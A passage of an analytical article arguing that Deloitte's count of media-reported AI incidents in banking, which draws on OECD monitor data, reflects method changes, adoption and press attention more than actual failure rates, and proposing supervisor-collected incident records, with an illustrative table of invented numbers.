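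The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, in the middle of Deloitte's period. The older system, described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, used a classifier trained on fewer than 2,000 examples and a very broad definition of AI that included simple statistical credit scoring. The OECD has been reclassifying the older events with the new method. If Deloitte took its data before that work was complete, it compared counts produced by two different methods. The older counts could be too low or too high, because the old system may have missed real incidents as well as counted events that the new one would leave out.

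Part of the increase also reflects growth in reported AI incidents across all industries. The part specific to finance is the rise in financial services' share of the total, from 1.8% in 2021 to 5.2% in 2025, a factor of about 2.9. If the share in 2022 was still close to 1.8%, reported incidents across all industries must have grown by a factor of about 2.8 to produce the roughly eightfold increase (2.9 × 2.8 ≈ 8).

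Neither factor is a failure rate. For failures of the banks' own systems, the count depends on three things:

Reported failures = systems in use × failures per system × share of failures reported

If banks used four times as many AI systems in 2025 as in 2022, and journalists reported twice the share of failures, the count would rise eightfold with no change in how often each system failed. These multiples are hypothetical, but both increases are likely. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so banks used very little generative AI that year, and editors had less interest in stories about it. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the monitor's data as a record of media coverage, which is a safer interpretation.

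Deloitte's figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile. According to its summary, the first half of 2026 had more incidents than all of 2025. The main text counts 247 by May, 20% more than in the same period of 2025, which implies about 206 in that earlier period. If those figures cover five months, the 2026 pace would give about 296 by the end of June. The summary could then be right only if the last seven months of 2025 had fewer than 90 incidents. The monthly average would have had to fall by about 70%, from 41 to under 13, while incidents were supposedly surging.

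The count still has some value. Reported harm and potential harm from AI in finance have probably increased, and supervisors can use individual cases to decide what to ask banks. But an eightfold rise in reports is not evidence that banks test their systems less well than they used to.

### Why the counts can't compare banks

Comparing the news reports with the Evident index to see whether higher-ranked banks fail more often would be misleading, even if every report was accurate. In 2025 the ten banks with the largest AI workforces rolled out, on average, nearly twice as many use cases per bank as the other forty. They are also better known, so their mistakes are more likely to make the news. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen if AI systems failed equally often in both groups.

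| | Top ten banks | Other forty banks |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems per bank | 40 | 20 |
| Failures per 100 systems a year | 5 | 5 |
| Failures per bank | 2 | 1 |
| Share that journalists report | 50% | 25% |
| Reported failures per bank | 1 | 0.25 |

The top ten would have four times as many reported failures per bank without being any worse at testing. The bias could also hide a real problem, because a bank with a strong communications team might keep failures out of the news, and one with poor monitoring might not notice them.

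Complete records would remove the reporting bias, but serious failures may be too rare to settle the question quickly. If one system in 100 failed seriously each year, the top ten banks would have 4 serious failures among their 400 systems, and the others 8 among their 800. If the top ten's failure rate were twice the others', each group would have 8. But even if the rates were equal, the top ten would have at least 8 of the 16 failures by chance about one time in eight. A researcher would need several years of data or would have to count smaller failures too.

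Banks already hold some of the data a better study would need. CommBank's framework requires staff to record operational risk and compliance incidents that involve AI and to find their root causes. A supervisor could collect such records from every bank, using one definition of an incident and one severity scale. It would also need to know how many systems each bank runs, how many customers use them, and whether validators tested each one before launch. The definition would have to cover decisions based on an AI system's expected results, or a bank could leave out a case like the voice bot because the software worked.

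With these records, a researcher could compare changes in failure rates at ranked and unranked banks. Recording who discovered each failure would also help. A bank that monitors its systems well may report more failures than one that doesn't, but its own staff should find most of them before customers complain. At CommBank, the staff answering the phones knew that calls were rising, but the bank changed its decision only after a union took the case to a tribunal.
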